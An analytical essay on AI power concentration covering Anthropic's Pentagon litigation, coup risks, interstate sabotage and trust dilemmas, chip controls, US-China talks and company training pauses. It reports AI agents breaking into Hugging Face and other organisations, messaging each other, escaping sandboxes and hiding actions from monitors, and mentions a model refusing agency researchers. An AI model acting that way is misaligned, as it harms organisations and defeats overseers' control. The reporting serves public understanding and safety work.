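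The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August the California court ruled one designation invalid and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. But in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person".

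The appeals court relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one government agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation the department was considering would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority found this fear reasonable and did not require hostile intent by Anthropic. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

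The ruling shows a difficulty with wanting AI to refuse to take part in a coup. A model that can refuse orders is less useful to a commander, who cannot be sure it will refuse only the orders it should. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and the limits they set could change with the company's owners or interests. But while "all lawful purposes" excludes a coup on paper, the government would usually be the first to judge whether its own order was lawful.

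Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. If a government can turn to four suppliers and each independently has an even chance of accepting its terms, at least one will accept 94 percent of the time. Having several companies instead of one may therefore make it easier for a government to get AI on its own terms, though it may also make a plot more likely to be exposed.

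The government may still face some of these limits. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". How much these terms restrain the military depends on their exact wording and on who interprets them.

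Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed in November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges will probably agree. Other parts of the state can still use the company's most sensitive products. unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) that by December Anthropic was offering a cybersecurity model to approved teams in American public bodies.

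### Whether courts, rivals and colleagues would stop a seizure

The California ruling is good evidence that courts can still protect a company from a president. But the two cases took six months to decide, and a coup could be over in days. Judges may also hesitate when they are most needed. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during "an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Courts also rely on officials to carry out their orders. If AI replaces those officials, its developers would have to build it to obey judges even when the head of government disagrees.

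Rival developers might detect a plot or help the government resist it. So might anyone with an open model, since the best open models have recently been only about four months behind the frontier, or perhaps eight on private tests. Exclusive access is therefore a weak basis for a coup at present. It would become a stronger one if AI progress sped up, because the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability. Wide access to similar models also offers little protection once an army has installed AI systems secretly loyal to a plotter, who by then controls weapons and no longer needs a lead in AI.

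Large organisations are rarely united, and Bostrom argued that conspirators have reason to fear that their partners will later exclude them. AI weakens this restraint because a plotter needs fewer partners. The plotter still has to get past the engineers, security staff and officials who control the model weights and chips. These people can block a plot unless their organisation has automated their jobs too.

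A plotter also has to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader points out that a person who uses AI to seize power cannot easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the AI has aims of its own, it could take the power for itself. This risk should deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not one who believes somebody else is about to seize power the same way.

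## How rival states respond to a lead

A foreign rival can do more about a lead than the leader's own courts and citizens can. It can try to catch up, steal the leader's work, obstruct it, attack it, bargain over it or accept second place. Governments often do several of these at once. In the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union ran a crash programme to build its own, copied a stolen American design and negotiated at the United Nations.

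### A follower's choices

Catching up is usually the safest response, but it is slow because new chip factories take years to build. It suits a follower that has time, or that expects the lead to fade. Stealing is quicker, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a capable state might be able to steal a model's weights despite strict security. Extreme security could also put off talented researchers, and it would concentrate the work in a few places that a rival could attack at the same time.

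A follower can also slow the leader without open fighting. It might withhold materials that the leader's factories need, persuade other countries not to buy the leader's AI, or secretly damage equipment. In Sytsma's simulations, slowing the leader worked much better when its lead came from hardware than when it came from AI improving AI.

A follower needs something to offer if it wants to bargain with the leader, such as trade or restraint in its own AI programme. A promise of restraint is worth most when the follower's programme is advanced enough to worry the leader. Most countries have no such programme and have already accepted that others will lead. A great power could also accept this if it expected the leader to treat it tolerably, or thought its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

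States that are behind take more risks if they believe that a rival's lead will become decisive. If they also believe that this will happen soon, they no longer have time for slow responses. A country that is a year behind and expects its rival's lead to become decisive within six months can't rely on its own research to catch up, so it has to steal, attack, bargain or give in.

The earlier example, in which a leader and a rival divide everything at stake in AI, shows how much the first belief matters. Suppose the rival can attack the leader's data centres. If the attack works, each side gets half of the stakes. If it fails, the rival gets the share it would have had anyway. Either way, the attack may start a war in which both lose everything. If the rival's share would have been 20 percent and the attack has an even chance of success, attacking gives it 35 percent on average when no war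 follows. Attacking is therefore better for the rival than not attacking as long as the chance of war is below 43 percent.

| Share the follower expects if it does nothing | Highest risk of war it accepts if the attack has a 50% chance of working | Highest risk of war it accepts if the attack has a 10% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11% | 2% |
| 20% | 43% | 13% |
| 5% | 82% | 47% |

A follower that expected to end up with nothing if it held back would attack whenever success was possible and war was not certain. The example probably overstates the case for attacking, because a leader that lost its data centres could rebuild them, and the follower would then have to attack again.

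### Threatened sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would interfere with the project. They could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres.

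Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in roughly this position, and they want governments to make it more stable. States could say in advance which projects would provoke which response, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can usually tell when one has happened. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so it must know how far the project has come and be able to set it back far enough.

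Critics doubt that rivals could detect a bid for dominance or act in time to stop it. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, but not what the models inside can do or whether researchers have just found a much better algorithm. An ordinary commercial training run may look the same from outside as a bid for dominance. If AI were already speeding up AI research, the last stage might take only weeks and use chips that the leader had owned for years.

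Stopping the project could be just as hard. A leader that is six months ahead and loses four months to sabotage is still two months ahead. Bombs can destroy chips, but the developer may keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and its researchers keep their knowledge. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, is among the sceptical replies to the proposal.

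These objections to deterrence are strongest late in a race. Earlier in the race, a rival might still slow a project that needed several more years and much more hardware. But the rival would also be less sure that the project threatened it, and less willing to risk a war.

A policy of sabotage also invites false alarms. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on when the danger would be greatest. Kreps fears a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed, because a fast but secret race would leave governments just as uncertain and give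 them less time to check a warning.

### Whether a state would attack

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND think that a preventive attack over AI is unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that its rival's lead will be decisive, that an attack will stop it, and that nothing less dangerous will work. Forecasts about AI are uncertain enough that a government could easily doubt any of these, which would give it a reason to wait.

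The history of nuclear weapons gives this view some support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons or could do Israel comparable harm. After the first attack, Iraq moved its weapons work into a larger secret programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Today, the United States or China could respond to an attack on its AI with nuclear weapons.

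Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, which gives followers another reason for restraint. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions. A well-prepared opponent could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its command systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. So even a leader with a far larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade another nuclear power. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction and turn societies against themselves.

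If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower can expect to survive as an independent state whoever wins the race, which puts it nearer the top row of the table than the bottom. Its losses could still be large, because nuclear weapons deter invasion but do much less to stop a richer rival from taking over export markets or setting technical standards.

The follower's leaders also have to believe that they are safe. Mueller, in the same collection, separates what AI can do from what decision makers think it can do. A first strike with AI might be unrealistic, but the fear that a rival will soon be capable of one could still lead to a preventive attack. Brundage warns that a state in this position might feel it had to strike first. The expert view that an attack is unlikely is only partly reassuring, because governments may not share the experts' doubts.

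Mueller describes three ways for a leader to avert an attack:

- It can make an attack less likely to work, by hardening or hiding its facilities and preparing to recover quickly.
- It can threaten retaliation. This works badly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.
- It can make peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology.

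These measures can conflict. A leader that hides its data centres may protect them from bombs, but the secrecy also gives its rival a reason to assume the worst about what is inside.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the fear of a decisive lead. They address people who want the United States to race for superintelligence as it once raced for the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept those people's assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would endanger the state that hoped to win it.

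The first assumption holds only if the improvement is so sudden that rivals can neither match it nor stop it in time, and if it also defeats their nuclear deterrents. If progress were gradual, other states could build similar systems and stay roughly level.

On these assumptions the leader runs a high risk of war, since its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think the attacker might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps a few small nuclear ones, hoping to keep the conflict limited. They do not expect it to begin with an all-out nuclear war, which would destroy it too. They cite a war game about a race for radically transformative AI, in which the players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct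 military conflict. This is weak evidence about governments, because players in a war game do not face the consequences.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the leader might escape this danger:

- Its rivals may not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing for it, and the leader would have no need to race either.
- The leader may keep its progress secret. That would be difficult for a project that needs enormous amounts of electricity, equipment and skilled labour.
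- Its rivals may think they can win the race themselves. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Even if no war broke out, the leader could lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that the assumptions used to justify racing imply a greater risk. An AI that could defeat every army in the world would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones.

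The leader might also avoid war, keep control of its AI and still lose its democracy to the few people who run the system. Katzke and Futerman regard these dangers as successive barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has an 80 percent chance of avoiding war, a 90 percent chance of keeping control and an 80 percent chance of remaining a democracy. Its chance of avoiding all three dangers is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58 percent.

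The argument doesn't apply to a country that seeks growth, exports or better conventional forces, because it can want these without assuming that AI would give it a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because both would rely on the same companies, chips and researchers.

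### From shared danger to cooperation

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a race is this dangerous, a state would rather hold back than win, as long as its rival also held back. That would make the race a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. They illustrate this with the following payoffs for one state, in a game that is the same for both.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
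| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The states are in equilibrium if both hold back or if both race, so each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If that probability is p, the expected payoff is 10 × p for holding back and 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even very imperfect methods of checking on a rival can make cooperation possible.

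That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. A decisive advantage could make winning more attractive and being the only state to hold back far worse. The next table shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint if either payoff changes.

| Payoffs | Confidence needed before holding back |
|---|---|
| Original game | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0 | 58% |
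| Both changes | 92% |

If racing alone were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence that the rival will hold back would justify restraint. Katzke and Futerman are right that a state needs less confidence as the value of mutual restraint rises relative to that of a joint race. But the assumption that makes a race so dangerous also makes misplaced trust more harmful.

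Another of their examples is much less encouraging than the table. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, which it regards as just as disastrous as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead, because that is 90 percent safe and holding back is only 80 percent safe. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would do the same. If it also counted the dangers of war and dictatorship from the earlier illustration, going ahead would be only 58 percent safe, and being 58 percent sure of China's restraint would be enough for it to hold back.

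Cooperation therefore depends on what leaders believe about the dangers as well as on the dangers themselves. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). An official can believe that a lead is decisive, and so accept the case for racing, while worrying much less about war and loss of control, the dangers that make the race a trap.

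Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could come to trust each other just by showing that they were rational. But in a trust dilemma, racing is a rational response to a rival who is expected to race. Two rational states that have been rivals for decades could stay in the worse equilibrium, in which both race, because neither has any evidence that the other will stop.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove that a state is complying often reveal too much about its other forces. The problem is worst for technologies with closely connected civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail for this reason. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to distinguish from other AI work, because it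 would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy.

It was easier in 2024 to believe that states could detect a rival's superintelligence project. If superintelligence develops gradually out of systems that companies train for their customers, inspectors will have no separate project to look for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

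States can sometimes cooperate with very little trust. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes dialogue between the United States and China as resting on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other. This can work for problems where neither side gains much by cheating. A country would want to know if a rival's AI had escaped and was attacking hospitals, whatever it thought of the rival's intentions. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would require much more trust, since cheating could give one side a decisive advantage.

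### Chip controls and their exceptions

American policy has so far tried to preserve the lead. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. One exception lets Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to China under licence. Bessent called the H200 Nvidia's second-tier chip and said it was the most advanced that China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

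Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, two days before President Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

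American officials disagree about how strict to be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips". He said he would also accept selling it none, but that China would then make the chips itself. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he had also suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This policy would keep China a certain distance behind, a more modest aim than keeping advanced chips out of China altogether.

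China has ordered few H200s. Bessent says this is because it is trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Earlier in the year, he put the American lead in AI at only three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. The two estimates are compatible, because a country can train good models with worse chips if it uses more of them or writes better software. But Bessent helps make the policy and has reasons to present it as a success.

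The few orders could mean that the controls are working, or that they have persuaded China not to depend on American chips even when it can buy them. The controls could slow Chinese developers now and still leave the United States with less influence over them in ten years. A Chinese government that expected AI to become decisive within two years would probably want every H200 it could get. Its reluctance is consistent with expecting a longer competition, although it may have other reasons, such as worries about security.

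China can obstruct American industry in return. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later that month. Both governments also had reasons to hold back, because their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and either could lose a great deal by ending it.

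### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* described the delegations as poorly matched, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this their only concrete understanding on AI, and noted that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

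Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be any talks if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to write American practices and values into rules and then spread them to the rest of the world.

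At their September summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said the next meeting of the dialogue would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

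At the time, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, reports that he also opposes sharing the technological lead with China. The September agreement did not require him to share it. Warning a rival about an accident is a much smaller concession than giving it a model, and giving up one's own model would be a larger concession still.

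Bessent set out larger aims for the talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. China had not publicly accepted these aims.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account said they had pledged greater cooperation on AI and would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", a clear change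 of tone since September. He did not say what they would be or when they would take effect.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

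| Subject | What the governments or leaders are said to have agreed | What remained an aim or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | To hold one, with a meeting by November | Any exchange of testing methods |
| Incident channel | To set one up | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Military decisions | To keep humans involved, according to Bessent | Any written text, and how it would work |
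| Joint guardrails | To establish some, according to Trump | Their content and timing |
| Strategic stability | To draw up an action plan, according to China | The plan itself |

The scope of the military understanding is uncertain because Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations. If it covers only major operations, an AI could still choose targets in a small battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved in every decision but would have little time to disagree.

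None of these agreements limits what either country may build, and Bessent said the competition would not affect the military understanding. He still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The talks therefore do not yet test whether the two countries could escape a trust dilemma, but they show that rivals can agree on some shared risks while still racing and obstructing each other.

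China's position may explain part of the caution. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks relations between the two countries may not have allowed much more than the limited results in September. He argues that China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A follower with that hope has little reason to accept rules that would freeze its position, and slowing down makes little sense for a leader that fears losing its place.

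The incident channel could be the first of these measures to become useful. In July, almost 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorised access would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they pass the report on.

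A useful warning might also reveal what a country's most advanced AI can do and how it escaped. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect that information.

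## When AI companies have slowed down or held models back

AI companies have made more detailed promises about slowing down than the American and Chinese governments have. One of the earliest is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

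A follower that kept such a promise could make a race much safer, since the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts precautions only because a follower might overtake it. But OpenAI has no obligations under the clause while it is ahead. OpenAI also judges how close a rival is and whether the rival shares its values. And the Charter says that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective.

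There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the arrangements meant to give the company good incentives. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes that the principles strongly emphasise the economic benefits of AI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI hasn't clearly broken its promise, because it can say that no rival has met the conditions.

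### Anthropic's pause and its lead

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise applied even if Anthropic was in the lead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made any promised delay depend on competitors.

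Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations. The table includes these and a fourth that the appendix does not cover.

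| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |
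| Competitors are close, and some have weak safety measures | None |

Anthropic's working definition of "highly capable" is demanding, since the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic's commitments do not cover the situation in which the pressure to race is strongest. The first commitment resembles the use of a lead for safety work that Greenblatt and Gan describe. It does not require Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, because Anthropic need not wait until a competitor catches up. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead, and it admits that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

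Gan's scenario only partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, because in it a lab that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. But the labs in his scenario are identical, while Anthropic worries that less careful developers would replace a more careful one.

People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One person who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, and called the change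 to a conditional one "massive".

The critic has a point even if the old promise was never binding. Outsiders could check compliance with the old policy by comparing Anthropic's safety measures with its own published requirements, but under the new one they would also have to know what its competitors were about to build. In return, Anthropic promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, outside review of some reports and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

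### Models that most customers could not use

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. American government agencies and private companies could use Mythos to find and fix such flaws, according to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*. Anthropic kept its own access, and in April 2026 it was comparing the model's research decisions with people's.

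When a developer restricts access to a model, it has to decide who may use it. OpenAI offers its GPT-Rosalind model only to organisations with "strong internal controls". James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told Jaano Junction that such limits were frustrating for researchers but right. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that it is harder to judge whether researchers outside American institutions are legitimate. Foreign scientists may therefore be denied access even when they would use a model as responsibly as the Americans who get it.

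OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers but withheld its most advanced cyber skills. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its system for measuring dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

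On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In one test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another, it took over a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra two days later but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. With its new training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

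Outsiders could examine some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's alignment by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each voluntarily given the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

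In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter default rules than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which made it less useful even for permitted cybersecurity work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI sacrificed product quality in this area, though it also cut the price by 20 percent and advertised better performance on other work.

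### The pauses of the summer

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after their own models had caused trouble. An early case at OpenAI involved a model built to work on one problem for a long time. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a limited internal trial had revealed failures its tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and improved its monitoring. It then gave staff restricted access again, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, so OpenAI had good reason to resume using it.

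OpenAI made a much larger stop after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, the company connected its agents to the attack. It first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack and early evidence about Astra's cyber skills as the reasons.

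Much of OpenAI's work continued or soon restarted, and its customers noticed no interruption. The company restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each project separately and prioritized safety research. Smaller training runs went ahead while the largest planned one remained on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experiments.

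OpenAI said the new precautions had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring now used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. When the monitoring system raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

Outside experts investigated the attack more closely than the pause. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings, and METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. A company can pause in response to a danger only if its decision makers know about it, and OpenAI's leaders were slow to learn what was happening. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one team had seen agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission, but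 the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It stopped external cyber tests and, for several weeks, paused the types of reinforcement learning it considered riskiest. It explained these measures in a post on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, so this pause, too, affected part of the company's research but did not stop its product releases.

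### How the September pause ended

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, though it still ran agents to test its defences. Product launches continued, and OpenAI's website lists the release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

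During the pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

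OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying no such route existed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

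OpenAI therefore chose when to stop, what to fix and when to restart, and the public learned of the restart three weeks late. The pause was still useful, because the agents found real flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and other organisations benefited from the repair. But a rival relying on public information to decide whether to slow down in return would not have known for those three weeks that training had resumed.

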